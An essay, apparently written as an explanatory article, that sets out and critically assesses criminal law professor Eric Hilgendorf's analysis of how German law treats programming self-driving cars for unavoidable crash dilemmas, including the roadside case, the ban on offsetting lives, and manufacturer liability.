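# Eric Hilgendorf on unavoidable collisions and the programming of self-driving cars

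## Does German law allow killing one person to save several?

Eric Hilgendorf is a professor of criminal law at the University of Würzburg who writes about how the law should deal with robots, software and self-driving cars. His university profile, *Prof. Dr. Dr. Eric Hilgendorf*, lists doctorates in philosophy and law, the latter for a study of manufacturers' criminal liability. One question he addresses is how engineers should program a car for a dilemma situation, a crash that the car can no longer avoid and in which every available manoeuvre harms someone. The car's crash algorithm is the set of rules its computer uses to choose among those manoeuvres. His main English text on this is "The dilemma of autonomous driving", a chapter in the conference volume *Digitization and the Law* (Hilgendorf and Feldle, 2018).

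Much of the chapter concerns one example, the roadside case. Three badly injured people, A, B and C, lie unconscious on the road after an accident. A fourth victim, D, has dragged himself to the roadside and is holding on to a signpost. A second car approaches, too fast to stop. If it stays in its lane, it will very probably kill A, B and C. If it swerves, it will miss them and kill D.

Philosophers have argued over cases like this since antiquity, but real drivers almost never decide them. Hilgendorf explains that a human driver can neither take in the situation nor turn the wheel in time, so lawyers have had little reason to analyse such cases. A computer with good sensors can do both, so somebody has to specify in advance what it should do. Hilgendorf argues that this control brings moral and legal responsibility. A manufacturer cannot avoid it by leaving the system out of the car or having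 the computer choose at random, because "the decision not to make a decision is also a decision". The responsibility belongs to people, since on his account only a person can answer for breaking a rule.

If only the signpost or a parked car is at the roadside, the approaching car must swerve, because German law puts lives before property. The case is harder when D is there.

### Lawful, or only unpunished

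A German criminal court asks, in a fixed order, whether an act matches the statutory description of an offence, such as intentional killing, whether it was unlawful, and whether the person can be blamed for it, which lawyers call culpability. Knowingly steering into D meets the first condition, so the argument is about the other two, and German law has a separate kind of defence for each. A justification applies at the second step and makes the act lawful. An excuse applies at the third and spares the person punishment, although the act remains unlawful.

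The driver escapes punishment whether the law justifies or merely excuses the swerve, but the distinction affects other people's rights and liability. The German Criminal Code (Strafgesetzbuch, or StGB), in the English translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice, allows self-defence only against an "unlawful attack". D therefore keeps that right against the driver if the law merely excuses the swerve, but would lose it if the law justified the swerve. The Code also punishes anyone who intentionally induces or helps another person to commit an intentional unlawful act, with each participant punished according to their own guilt. A passenger who shouts at the driver to swerve could therefore face punishment even if the driver has an excuse.

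### Three defences for a driver who swerves

Suppose a human driver with freakishly quick reflexes sees all four people, swerves and kills D.

The first defence to consider is justifying necessity (§ 34 StGB), because it would make the swerve lawful. It requires a present danger to life or another legal interest that cannot be averted in any other way. The interest saved must "substantially outweigh" the interest harmed, taking into account the degree of danger to each, and the act must be an adequate means of averting the danger. Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, complained that the debate on self-driving cars concentrates on the "substantially outweighs" test and treats the other conditions only in fragments. That neglect matters little in this driver's case, because the danger is seconds away, he cannot brake, and the defence fails on the weighing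 of interests anyway.

On what Hilgendorf calls the almost unanimous view, three lives do not substantially outweigh one, because each life is already the highest value in law. Killing an innocent person is therefore unlawful however many people it saves, whether 100, 1,000 or 100,000. German lawyers call this principle the Verrechnungsverbot, or ban on offsetting lives. "Innocent" here covers people who have done nothing that would oblige them to bear a special risk, and who have not taken one on through their job, as soldiers and firefighters do.

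This reasoning has a gap, however. Hilgendorf stresses that no life counts more than any other, then says that many lives cannot count for more than one. The second claim does not follow from the first, because three lives of equal value could add up to more than one life, just as three equal coins add up to more than one coin. He closes the gap a few lines later with a further premise, that the law may not oblige a person to give up his life for the benefit of others. That premise concerns what anyone may demand of D, so the number of people lying on the road is irrelevant to it. Basing Hilgendorf's position on this premise is also the more charitable reading. If lives did not add up at all, he could not also hold, as he does, that killing three people is a greater wrong than killing one.

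Excusing necessity, § 35 StGB, does not require this kind of weighing. It covers someone who commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty from themselves, a relative or another person close to them. The standard illustration is the plank of Carneades, an ancient thought experiment in which two shipwrecked people reach a plank that can carry only one. The survivor who pushes the other off has killed unlawfully, but German law does not punish him. The roadside driver cannot use this defence, because he is in no danger himself and A, B and C are strangers to him. If B were his daughter, he probably could. However, the excuse is not available to people who could be expected to accept the danger, in particular because they caused it, so it might not cover a driver who had been speeding. If the excuse did apply, it would also apply if the daughter were lying there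 alone.

A driver who kills to save strangers can rely only on supra-legal necessity, an unwritten excuse for extreme conflicts that § 35 does not cover. Hilgendorf bases this excuse on psychology. People facing such a choice grow more uneasy as the number of innocent victims rises, and eventually they will decide to kill the smaller number. The criminal law can take account of that by excusing them. The driver who swerves to save A, B and C may therefore well go unpunished, although killing D is still unlawful.

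This last excuse is weaker than he suggests. No statute sets it out, its conditions are unclear, and a judge could not use the point about unease to decide whether three against one is extreme enough. The excuse also fits a driver much better than a programmer, who, as Schuster notes in lecture slides on the same problem, is under no acute pressure when writing the code.

### The older cases behind the ban

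The most disturbing precedents are the trials after the Second World War of doctors and heads of asylums who had helped the Nazi regime select mentally ill patients for killing. Some of them told the courts that they had let some patients die to save a considerably larger number. Many of these stories turned out to be false, but the courts had to decide what would follow if one were true. In a 1949 case from Münster, the trial court acquitted three doctors who had kept some patients off the lists, on the ground of supra-legal necessity. The Supreme Court for the British Zone denied that this was a permissible weighing of interests, since all human lives have equal worth, but allowed that the doctors might escape punishment on personal grounds. Hilgendorf reaches the same split result for the roadside driver. He cites another ruling of the British Zone court and a Federal Court of Justice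 decision reported in 1953 as authority for the ban on weighing lives against each other.

Hilgendorf traces the German version of the railway case to a 1951 article by the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel, with a forerunner in a 1926 book. In his retelling, a railway car rolls downhill towards five workers, and a switchman can save them only by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The British philosopher Philippa Foot discussed the same kind of choice in 1967, and it became a standard topic in English-language moral philosophy, known as the trolley problem. Schuster treats the switchman, the trolley and the ordinary road accident as the same problem, and concludes that § 34 cannot justify the killing where there are lives on both sides, though it may still be excused.

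In a footnote, Hilgendorf instead suggests that the roadside case probably corresponds to the "fat man" variant of the trolley problem, in which someone pushes a heavy bystander off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. That seems wrong. The five can be saved only by using the bystander's body, whereas the swerve would work just as well if D were not there, and everyone would live. D is in the position of the worker on the side track. This difference does not affect whether the swerve is lawful, because the ban covers both variants. But many people who would divert the trolley would refuse to push the man, so the comparison makes swerving look worse than it is.

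In the 2000s the problem reached the Federal Constitutional Court. A provision of the Aviation Security Act, § 14(3), had allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void. A state that shoots down such a plane, the judges reasoned, treats the passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to rescue other people, and so violates their dignity. The judges also dealt with the objection that the passengers are doomed anyway. A person's life and dignity have the same protection however long that person has left to live, and in practice nobody on the ground could be sure that the passengers were beyond saving. If only the attackers were on board, dignity would be no obstacle, since they set events in motion and could stop at any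 time. (The whole provision fell all the same, because the federal legislature had lacked the power to pass it.)

D has a stronger claim to protection than those passengers, because they would probably have died within minutes anyway, whereas D survives if the car stays in its lane. If the state may not save others by killing people who are about to die, it is hard to see how anyone could be allowed to do so by killing D.

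The ruling does not settle the roadside case by itself, because it concerns what the legislature may permit the state to do, not what a private driver may do. The Federal Constitutional Court expressly left open how the criminal law should judge someone who shot the plane down anyway. Hilgendorf writes in a footnote that the court alluded to an excuse for the pilot, which goes further than the passage does. His claim that the decision cannot be the last word is more defensible. The ruling still bears on § 34, because the judges also held that the legislature may not classify such a killing as lawful. Section 34 is itself legislation, so a court that read it as permitting the killing of D would come close to what the judgment rules out.

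Public opinion seems to oppose the ban on offsetting lives. Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, published in 2015, is about a soldier on trial for shooting down a hijacked airliner. When a film of it was televised in October 2016, about 86% of the viewers who voted wanted an acquittal, according to press reports that Hilgendorf cites. But a court can acquit either because the act was lawful or because the soldier has an excuse, so the vote does not show how many viewers rejected the ban and how many just did not want him imprisoned.

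### Dignity as the ground of the ban

Hilgendorf bases the ban on Article 1 of the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949, which protects human dignity. He argues that after 1945 the drafters deliberately made the individual the point of reference for the whole legal system. He quotes the opening sentence that the constitutional convention at Herrenchiemsee proposed for the article in 1948: "The state exists for the people, not the people for the state." He contrasts this with theocracy, which puts the will of God first, and with the Nazi and Stalinist dictatorships, which put the collective first. If the law could offset D's life against other lives in an emergency, D would no longer be its point of reference, because his right to live would depend on who else was lying on the road.

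Hilgendorf then raises an objection to the idea of human dignity on which his argument rests. The idea is a product of European history. It goes back to ancient Greece, took shape with Renaissance humanists such as Pico della Mirandola and with the Enlightenment, and gained its present emphasis in Germany as a reaction to the crimes of the Nazi period. It is not obvious to everyone, and its history does not show that it is correct. Hilgendorf grants this and says the objection goes to the core of the matter. He also quotes with approval a commentary on the Criminal Code that counts the ban among the convictions German criminal lawyers often invoke and rarely examine.

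Hilgendorf replies that defenders of these values have claimed universal validity for them since the Enlightenment, and that the Basic Law adopted them, whatever their origin, so they are binding in Germany. The second point is enough for a German judge, who has to apply Article 1 whether or not philosophers agree on it. The first point is weaker, because claiming that an idea is universally valid does not show that it is. He offers little to persuade someone who starts from a different view of what the law is for, so his conclusion is best read as one about German law.

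### If the car just stays in its lane

One possible solution remains, because German law judges a failure to rescue more leniently than a killing. If someone has two duties to act and can fulfil only one, he may choose between them, and the law justifies his neglect of the other. The interest he protects need only equal the one he neglects, not "substantially outweigh" it. For example, a father who can save only one of his two drowning children does no wrong to the other.

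Someone who defends driving straight on could try to apply this rule by arguing that the car does not kill A, B and C but only fails to save them, since it could save them only by swerving and killing D. Their deaths would then result from an omission, and a conflict of duties might justify them. This would be convenient because at least one of the two manoeuvres would be lawful.

Hilgendorf admits that the argument is acceptable "from a purely logical point of view" but rejects it. Running a person over is an action, and it remains one even if the driver could have steered left or right. Otherwise a large share of ordinary traffic offences would also be omissions, since the driver could almost always have steered differently. This is a good reply, and probably sufficient. The father at the lake did not put his children in the water, whereas the driver is operating the car that kills A, B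 and C.

He adds that driving straight ahead is often not an option. At a fork in the road, for example, the car may have to go left and hit one person or go right and hit another. That is true, but it shows only that the omission argument would not cover every dilemma. In the roadside case the car can go straight on, so his objection does not apply.

Hilgendorf is still unsure whether a defence made for human beings with conflicting duties applies to a machine that follows an algorithm. He expects a court to take the perspective of the person in the car's path. The car infringes that person's right to life and physical integrity under Article 2 of the Basic Law, whether it turns to hit him or carries straight on. For A, lying on the road, an action is hard to distinguish from an omission. This argument is not quite conclusive, because a justification can make even a serious infringement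 lawful, and the question was whether one exists. But together with the point about running people over, it means that anyone who wants to call the three deaths a mere failure to rescue has to argue for that description.

So neither manoeuvre in the roadside case is lawful, but the car must carry out one of them. Hilgendorf would program it to stay in its lane.

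## When should a car be programmed to hit fewer people?

If killing D is unlawful and killing A, B and C is unlawful too, the ban on offsetting lives gives an engineer no reason to program one manoeuvre rather than the other. Hilgendorf therefore adds the idea of degrees of wrong, which allows unlawful killings to be ranked.

Hilgendorf begins with the rule that killing an innocent person is always unlawful. He then imagines a misanthropic programmer whose cars kill as many people as possible whenever a crash is unavoidable. Someone who believed that one death is as bad as many would have no objection to this program, but hardly anyone would accept it. He also describes a "Bavaria friendly" algorithm that makes cars kill as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it. He concludes that killing more people is a greater wrong than killing fewer, and that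 anyone who cannot avoid both must choose the lesser wrong. Otherwise the law would treat the additional victims as negligible.

The misanthropic programmer is a better example than the Bavarian algorithm. As Hilgendorf says in a footnote, people reject the Bavarian algorithm largely because it makes their treatment depend on where they are, so their reaction is poor evidence about whether cars should be programmed to hit fewer people.

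Stealing ten thousand euros is worse than stealing ten, though both are unlawful. A legal duty to commit the lesser of two wrongs is stranger than this ranking, because a person who obeyed it would do what the law requires and still act unlawfully. Both can be true if the duty is a fallback: the law forbids killing anyone, but requires a person who cannot avoid killing to kill as few people as possible. In *Unfallalgorithmen*, the philosopher Schäffner (2024) similarly calls crash dilemmas insoluble, meaning that people can decide them but not solve them, and that the reasons for the option they reject remain valid afterwards.

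### Where German law already counts lives

Hilgendorf disputes the common claim among German lawyers that nobody may quantify human life, arguing that courts and officials do so regularly. Courts punish someone who has killed many people more severely than someone who has killed one, and whether arson is aggravated under the Criminal Code depends partly on how many people the fire injures. If the police can carry out a necessary operation in two equally effective ways, they must choose one that endangers one bystander over one that endangers five. They must limit deaths even among terrorists, so they may not bomb a whole group if a less deadly measure would stop the attack. In *Tod durch Algorithmus* (2019), von Ungern-Sternberg, a law professor in Trier, adds the example of the law of armed conflict, under which the expected number of civilian deaths affects whether an attack is lawful.

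Sentencing is the closest parallel, because a court compares one wrong with another. But it does so after the killing, and the offender should not have killed anyone. The police choose in advance, but in Hilgendorf's example they choose between risks, and he only asks whether the same should hold when some deaths are almost certain. In his other example, a lifeguard can rescue either one child or a group of three, and he says German legal doctrine has not settled which choice is right. These examples refute the claim that German law never counts lives, but they do not show that anyone may select a victim by counting.

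### Three children in front of a car

The case that best supports Hilgendorf involves three children who run into a narrow street, one in front of the car's left side and two in front of its right. The car can neither stop nor get past them. It will hit all three if it goes straight on, one if it steers left, and two if it steers right. Hilgendorf considers steering left "ethically and legally necessary", provided that each child is equally likely to suffer equally serious injuries, although hitting the one child is still unlawful. He rejects driving straight on and calling the result destiny or the will of God.

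Hilgendorf takes the number of people into account in this case because the children form a symmetrical risk community, a group whose members all face the same danger before the car's computer decides. The danger does not have to be acute yet, as long as everyone in the group is, in principle, equally at risk.

Steering left rather than going straight is easy to defend, because the child on the left is hit either way and the other two escape. This argument does not weigh one life against two, and even someone who rejects degrees of wrong should accept it. But it works equally well for steering right, which would spare the child on the left and leave the other two no worse off, so the number of children hit matters only in the choice between left and right.

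To isolate that choice, suppose the car reaches a fork in the road and must go left and kill one person or go right and kill two. (Hilgendorf mentions a fork, but with one person on each side.) The person on the left would survive if the car went right, so he does lose something. Hilgendorf has to say that the car should go left, since all three people are in the same danger. Otherwise, he could argue, the second person on the right would make no difference.

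The person on the left can answer with Hilgendorf's own premise that the law may not oblige anyone to give up his life for others. D can say the same at the roadside, and Hilgendorf agrees in that case. But D was safe, whereas at the fork it was not settled who would be hit until the computer chose. That difference is a good reason not to treat the person on the left as an outsider, but a weaker reason for saying that he must be the one to die. The argument from degrees of wrong depends entirely on it.

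Hilgendorf was less strict about the children in an interview with Automobilwoche, a German trade paper for the car industry, after the ethics commission had reported. He accepted either steering towards the one child, which he said he would dare to do, or not steering at all and leaving all three to fate. He did not explain why he now accepted the second option, which he dismisses in the chapter. The chapter is more convincing, because going straight on means hitting two more children for no one's benefit, which is hard to reconcile with his insistence that every life counts.

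### The roadside and the falling aircraft

Hilgendorf reaches the opposite result in the roadside case, where the car is heading for A, B and C, and D is out of its way. Swerving toward D would redistribute the chances of survival, which he considers incompatible with putting the individual first. He is hesitant, conceding that social morality is "not quite clear" on the case.

Staying in the lane kills three people instead of one, so it is the greater wrong if only degrees of wrong count. Hilgendorf writes that one must always follow the principle of the lesser evil when lives conflict, but he does not follow it here. His position is consistent only if the car must first avoid endangering anyone who was safe, and then kill as few as possible of those already in danger. On that reading, the car would have to stay in its lane even if thirty people were lying there.

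The result would also depend on where the car happened to be pointing when the computer made its decision. Suppose the car is changing lanes when its brakes fail, with three people ahead in one lane and one person in the other. If the decision came a second earlier or later, a different group would be "safe". Hilgendorf does not say how to determine which moment counts.

His example of a pilot raises the same difficulty. The pilot of a crashing aircraft can bring it down in an almost uninhabited area, killing everyone on board and a few people on the ground, or in a densely populated one, killing perhaps a thousand more. Hilgendorf argues that the pilot has a legal duty to choose the almost uninhabited area. The people on board die either way, so the issue is whether those on the ground share the same risk. In a footnote, he suggests that one could treat their risks as equal if the aircraft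 is still far from any possible crash site.

That is plausible for an aircraft that might come down anywhere within gliding range. But if it is already descending on the city, the people in the countryside are as safe as D was, and the roadside rule would require the pilot to carry on into the city, which few people would accept. The footnote avoids this result only by assuming that the aircraft is still far away.

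Hilgendorf adds that the people on the ground could lawfully try to shoot the aircraft down in self-defence. But self-defence permits harm to an attacker, and the passengers are not attacking anyone. On the Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning, they keep their protection even though they have only minutes to live.

The switchman is a better comparison for the roadside case than the "fat man", and German lawyers also disagree about whether he has an excuse. According to what von Ungern-Sternberg takes to be the prevailing view, he has one only if the people he kills were in the same danger as the people he saves, and the worker on the side track was not. Hilgendorf protects D for the same reason. The view von Ungern-Sternberg describes is harsher on human drivers than Hilgendorf's chapter is, since it generally denies an excuse to a driver who steers into uninvolved people. Von Ungern-Sternberg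 cites another article by Hilgendorf, from 2018, in support of this view.

### Drawing lots

An engineer who did not want to choose between the children could install a random number generator. Hilgendorf calls this unconvincing but "possibly sustainable". The generator might select the option in which the car hits all three children, and he asks who could justify that to the parents. Using a generator also would not relieve anyone of responsibility. He raises the same objection to letting each owner choose a setting in advance, which in his view only postpones the problem.

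The first objection fails if the engineer removes the option of going straight on, so that the generator picks only between left and right. The second is true of every program, including Hilgendorf's own. The real drawback of a lottery is that more children die on average. If every child the car hits dies, always steering left causes one death, while tossing a coin causes an average of one and a half. A lottery that gave the car a two-in-three chance of going left would cause an average of one and a third. But the child on the left, who has no chance of surviving under Hilgendorf's rule, would have a one-in-two chance with the coin and a one-in-three chance with the weighted lottery.

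Some people will think that chance is worth the drawbacks. Von Ungern-Sternberg considers random selection constitutionally permissible because it distributes the risk equally, and compares it to the lottery that the United States used to draft soldiers for the Vietnam War.

### Age, sex, helmets and the odds of injury

Hilgendorf excludes age, sex, ethnicity and health as reasons for choosing a victim, because the Basic Law does not allow them to affect the value of a life. Von Ungern-Sternberg agrees, although most participants in a worldwide online survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology preferred saving children over older people. She points out that an 18-year-old and an 88-year-old each have one vote, even though the 18-year-old will live with the results of an election for much longer.

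Hilgendorf would take the probability of injury into account. If a car must either almost certainly kill one person or expose one or two people to a low risk of death, he thinks it should do the latter. He doubts that engineers will be able to calculate exact probabilities in the foreseeable future and expects rough comparisons such as "very likely" and "very unlikely".

In an example with invented figures, a car must go left or right at a fork. The one person on the left has a 90% risk of dying if the car hits him, and the two people on the right have a 20% risk each. A car programmed to hit fewer people would go left, but one programmed to minimize expected deaths would go right, because 0.4 is less than 0.9. If the risk on the right were 50% each, the expected deaths there would rise to 1.0, and the car should go left under either rule. A rough label such as "unlikely" might cover both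 20% and 50%, so it might be too imprecise to determine which way the car should go.

The rule for the roadside also conflicts with Hilgendorf's remarks on probability. Suppose that swerving would expose D to a 2% risk of death and save three people from almost certain death. In his closing theses, Hilgendorf says that a car should not endanger people who were not at risk, but those remarks favour swerving. So does § 34, because it takes the degree of danger into account. He does not discuss the conflict. The car should probably swerve, in which case the ban on redistribution cannot cover every small risk.

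Hilgendorf also cannot keep probability entirely separate from personal characteristics. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites accident statistics in which a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age in the same collision, and a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A program that ignored these differences would underestimate the danger to women and older people, but using them would make it steer towards men and the young more often. She accepts this result because the aim is to prevent deaths and the program does not rate anyone's life lower. Hilgendorf's theses exclude personal characteristics but include probability, so they do not settle whether a program may use such statistics.

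The same problem arises when a car must hit one of two cyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Minimising injury means hitting the cyclist with the helmet, which penalises the more careful cyclist and gives others a reason not to wear one. Hilgendorf also rules out hitting the other cyclist for being careless, since it is not a car's job to educate road users. He proposes that the car should make a collision less likely and ignore protective equipment, though he calls this only one of several acceptable policies.

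But the car cannot avoid a collision in this example, so his proposal does not determine whom to hit. If the car ignores the helmet, it has no basis for distinguishing the two cyclists, and the obvious solution is to choose at random. Hilgendorf's objections to a lottery are weak here, since it would not cause any more deaths. He also needs to explain why a helmet should not count when other facts that affect the probability of injury do. A good explanation is that counting helmets would give cyclists an incentive to ride without them, but this is a reason of public policy and does not follow from his account of wrongs.

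### The objection that lives do not add up

Some criminal lawyers reject the lesser evil as a guide for crash algorithms. They argue that the law protects separate people who each have their own rights, and that no larger being suffers two deaths when two people die. At the fork, the person on the left has as strong a claim to live as anyone on the right, and being outnumbered does not weaken that claim. In their view, the rule that a person must tolerate harm when a much weightier interest is at stake rests on a limited duty of solidarity, which stops well short of requiring anyone to give up their life.

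Hilgendorf can accept much of this. He does not add lives together to make a killing lawful, and the person on the left keeps whatever right he has to resist. He uses the count only to decide which of two unlawful acts the car should carry out. His critics still have to program the car, and if every claim is equal, they will end up tossing a coin or choosing freely. Then each person on the right can complain that the result would have been the same if the other had not been there. This reply does not refute the objection, but it shows that refusing to count has a drawback too.

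He could also argue from the position of road users before any accident happens. Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, examines a program that weighs potential victims against each other to minimise the number and severity of injuries, and asks whether it would use them as mere means, increase the risk for certain groups or create bad incentives. According to von Ungern-Sternberg, Hevelke and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin argue for such a program on the grounds that a moral rule should serve the interests of everyone it affects, judged in advance, and that a rule that reduces deaths does this by improving everyone's chance of surviving. If you knew you would be one of the three people at the fork, but not which one, your risk of death would be one in three under Hilgendorf's rule and one in two if the car tossed a coin.

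However, this argument also supports swerving in the roadside case. If you are equally likely to be any of the four people there, your risk of death is three in four if the car stays in its lane and one in four if it swerves. Von Ungern-Sternberg accepts this consequence, and in her example a car is allowed to turn onto the pavement and kill one pedestrian instead of four on the road. She argues that this is compatible with human dignity because a general rule of this kind distributes the risks of self-driving cars to protect as many lives as possible, without valuing anyone's life less than another's. A person is in one group or the other by chance.

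Hilgendorf's best answer is that people are not equally likely to be in each position. Someone who mostly walks on pavements would take on risk that would otherwise fall on people who use the road, and Hevelke asks about this kind of shift between groups. Von Ungern-Sternberg herself describes a rule that would prevent it. Self-driving cars could stay on the road in every dilemma, or even in their own lane, much as a train stays on its rails, so that people would know where they were safe. She considers this permissible but not required. The rule gives Hilgendorf a better reason for protecting D than the direction one car happens to be travelling. But a rule that only keeps cars on the road does not protect someone standing in the next lane, whom Hilgendorf would also spare.

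## Is the manufacturer liable, and must the car protect its passengers?

Under German civil law, liability for a fatal crash largely does not depend on fault. The car's keeper is liable, the keeper's insurer pays, and the insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer if the product was faulty. Criminal liability, however, requires a person who acted intentionally or negligently. Schuster (2016) explains in *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller* that the keeper cannot be punished without fault, the person behind the wheel has usually not been negligent, and a court cannot punish the machine. That leaves the manufacturer and its developers, and Schuster asks whether they could even be charged with intentional homicide.

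Hilgendorf's view gives manufacturers some reason to worry. If killing an innocent person is always unlawful, a company that sells enough self-driving cars will probably cause an unlawful death eventually, however well it programs them. But Hilgendorf wants these cars on the road and argues that a careful manufacturer commits no offence.

### Accepted risk

The two claims are compatible. The death is unlawful because the car has infringed the victim's right to life without justification, while negligence depends on how the manufacturer had designed, tested and sold the car. Hilgendorf writes in his chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle that developing and installing a collision avoidance system is not a misdeed, even if a death it later causes is a wrong.

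Hilgendorf relies on accepted risk (erlaubtes Risiko), the doctrine that making a useful but dangerous product is not negligent if the manufacturer keeps the risk as low as reasonably possible. He credits the criminal lawyer Karl Binding with the first detailed analysis of the idea. Binding wrote in 1919 that the more indispensable an action is, the more risk a person may take in performing it without legal consequences, but that nobody may create more risk than necessary.

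The first question is therefore whether the benefits clearly outweigh the harm. The state permits motor traffic on that basis, although it knows that people will die. Self-driving cars might also qualify, since Schuster reports that 3,475 people died on German roads in 2015 and puts the human driver's share of the accident risk at 86%. If the benefits are large enough, the next question is whether the manufacturer kept the danger down. A manufacturer that did so is not negligent just because someone dies.

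Hilgendorf compares collision avoidance systems with seat belts and airbags, which save many people and occasionally kill someone. Their manufacturers are not negligent if they design them as safely as current technology allows. The comparison supports his general point but fits a crash algorithm less well. An airbag that kills someone does so by accident, and the victim is usually the person it was meant to protect. A car that steers towards one child to avoid two others is following its programmer's instructions, and that child gains nothing from the manoeuvre. Hilgendorf also mentions powerful engines and steel bodywork, which are closer comparisons because they endanger people outside the car, but they do not select a victim either.

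When programming and installing the system, the manufacturer must do everything possible and reasonable, given the state of the art, to prevent harm. It must then make sure the system is monitored, regularly serviced and, where possible, updated. The system may not create more risk than its benefits require. Following technical rules counts in the manufacturer's favour but is not always enough, because the rules may be out of date or a particular case may require more care.

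Hilgendorf says in a footnote that manufacturers cannot reasonably be required to spend so much that they endanger their competitiveness or their existence. This limit is generous to manufacturers, because if every competitor leaves out an expensive sensor, a company that installs it may lose customers. The whole industry could then use the footnote to defend leaving the sensor out.

The Japanese criminal lawyer Imai (2021), in *自動運転の安全性を担保する法制度*, proposes a more exact test, adapted from an American negligence case of 1947. A manufacturer should have taken a further precaution if

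extra cost < reduction in (probability of harm × size of harm).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a better sensor would cost €2 million across a fleet and cut the probability of a €100 million loss by three percentage points. It would prevent €3 million of expected harm, so the manufacturer should install it. Imai argues that German doctrine already relies mainly on this kind of cost-benefit analysis but expresses it in normative language, which makes a decision harder to check afterwards. This is a fair criticism of Hilgendorf's footnote, but Imai's test requires a price for a human life, which is awkward for anyone who calls each life the highest value in law.

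### Are the deaths intentional?

On Hilgendorf's account, accepted risk only limits negligence, so it does not help a manufacturer who kills intentionally. In German law, intention can include knowingly accepting a death one does not want. Hilgendorf has to explain why a company does not knowingly accept such a death when its cars are statistically almost certain to harm someone.

He answers in another footnote that nobody can know in advance when or where such an accident will happen, or who will cause it. Imai agrees, citing him. Mitsch thinks the debate has neglected the issue, and asks why writing software for these cars is not attempted manslaughter when the programmer knows they may one day kill someone without justification.

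Hilgendorf's answer works for ordinary manufacturers, who also know that some of their cars will kill people. It is less convincing for a crash algorithm, because the programmer has specified what the car will do to its victim. The programmer does not know who that victim will be, but someone who leaves a bomb in a railway station does not know who will walk past it either, and he still kills intentionally. A better argument is that any one car will almost certainly never face a dilemma, so the programmer can reasonably trust that it will not kill anyone. But that argument gets weaker as more cars run the program.

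### What the victim may do

Hilgendorf insists that nobody has to accept being killed just because the manufacturer was careful. The person in the car's path may try to avoid the danger or defend himself. Hilgendorf bases this right on justifying necessity rather than self-defence under § 32 of the Criminal Code, because he does not consider the car's movement an attack of the kind that section requires.

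The right under § 34 is much weaker than the right of self-defence, which can permit killing an attacker. Section 34 does not justify killing anyone innocent, so a pedestrian could wreck an empty car to save his life but could not lawfully kill a passenger.

Mitsch illustrates this with a self-driving car that is heading for an unconscious man. A lorry driver saves him by ramming the car, which kills its passengers. Only defence of another person could justify the killing, and that defence requires an unlawful human attack. The passengers may have been reading or asleep, as they are entitled to be, and nobody would expect a taxi passenger to grab the steering wheel. Mitsch concludes that self-driving cars considerably worsen the legal position of potential victims.

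This makes Hilgendorf's claim that the death is unlawful matter less in practice. D could defend himself against a human driver whose swerve the law merely excuses, but not against a driverless car.

### The dispute with Engländer

The criminal lawyer Armin Engländer opposed this use of accepted risk in a 2016 article in the journal ZIS. According to Hilgendorf, Engländer thinks the doctrine applies only if the activity is generally useful and the person cannot prevent the harm in the individual case without giving up the activity. The person must also not be responsible for being unable to prevent it. Engländer argues that the user of a self-driving car fails this requirement, because different programming could "very simply" have avoided the harm.

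Hilgendorf replies that the manufacturer can change the program but the user cannot. The user could avoid the harm only by not starting the car, which means giving up the activity. The user also cannot foresee the particular accident, so he is not negligent in the first place. This is a good reply if only the manufacturer can set the program, but it would not work if owners could choose their own crash settings, because they would then have some control over whom the car hits.

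Hilgendorf also finds it confusing that Engländer later accepts the doctrine for manufacturers in some circumstances, although they can change the program. But Engländer's position may be consistent. Mitsch quotes him as saying that a manufacturer must not program a car to save its user by sacrificing another road user, unless that person caused the danger. Wörner's *Der Weichensteller 4.0* (2019) cites him as applying accepted risk where the program stops the car from swerving into an uninvolved person. He may therefore mean that the manufacturer had a lawful alternative if the car swerves into a bystander, but not if it stays in its lane. Hilgendorf would also keep the car in its lane, so the two may disagree less about manufacturers than Hilgendorf's reply suggests.

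Hilgendorf and Engländer disagree about how the doctrine works. Hilgendorf uses it to limit the duty of care, so that the manufacturer is not negligent. Engländer uses it to exclude objective attribution, the requirement that a death must count legally as the defendant's doing and not just as something he helped to cause. The difference matters if a court finds that the programmer acted intentionally. Hilgendorf's version would then be no defence, but Engländer's could still be one, because without attribution there is no completed homicide, intentional or negligent. Hilgendorf's argument therefore depends heavily on his footnote about intent.

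### The programmer as switchman

Wörner, a professor of criminal law in Konstanz, argues that a programmer is legally in the same position as the switchman in Welzel's railway case. In her example, five teenagers run in front of a self-driving car, which can avoid them only by swerving and killing a mother and her child. She argues that a programmer who deliberately set the car to swerve cannot justify the killing, even under the doctrine of accepted risk. That doctrine underlies some justifications, such as citizen's arrest, where a person has to act before he can establish the facts. But the only reason the programmer can give is that he wants a way out of the dilemma, which Wörner considers insufficient.

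Wörner considers it lawful to program the car not to swerve, so whoever does so does not need to rely on the doctrine of accepted risk. She thinks the doctrine covers only the errors that remain after correct programming, for example if the car fails to detect an escape route and wrongly classifies the situation as a dilemma.

Hilgendorf can answer much of this. He uses degrees of wrong and the symmetrical risk community, not accepted risk, to decide whom the car should hit. A manufacturer who has followed those rules can then rely on accepted risk, but one whose car swerves into the mother and child has broken them. He and Wörner would both keep the car in its lane and spare the programmer punishment, although she considers that choice lawful and he still considers the teenagers' deaths unlawful.

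Her objection is more serious in the case of the three children, where Hilgendorf's program is designed to steer towards one of them. The manufacturer then has to rely on accepted risk for a death that the programmer has specified, rather than for a leftover error. Wörner notes that the prevailing view treats killing one member of an endangered group to save the others as unlawful. She suggests that accepted risk might limit liability if the car tries to avoid everyone and fails, but leaves the details open. Her suggestion would not clearly cover a program that steers towards the child on the left because there are two on the right.

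Hilgendorf also says manufacturers must reduce the damage to the "absolute minimum". Given his answer to the roadside case, he must mean the minimum possible without endangering anyone who was safe.

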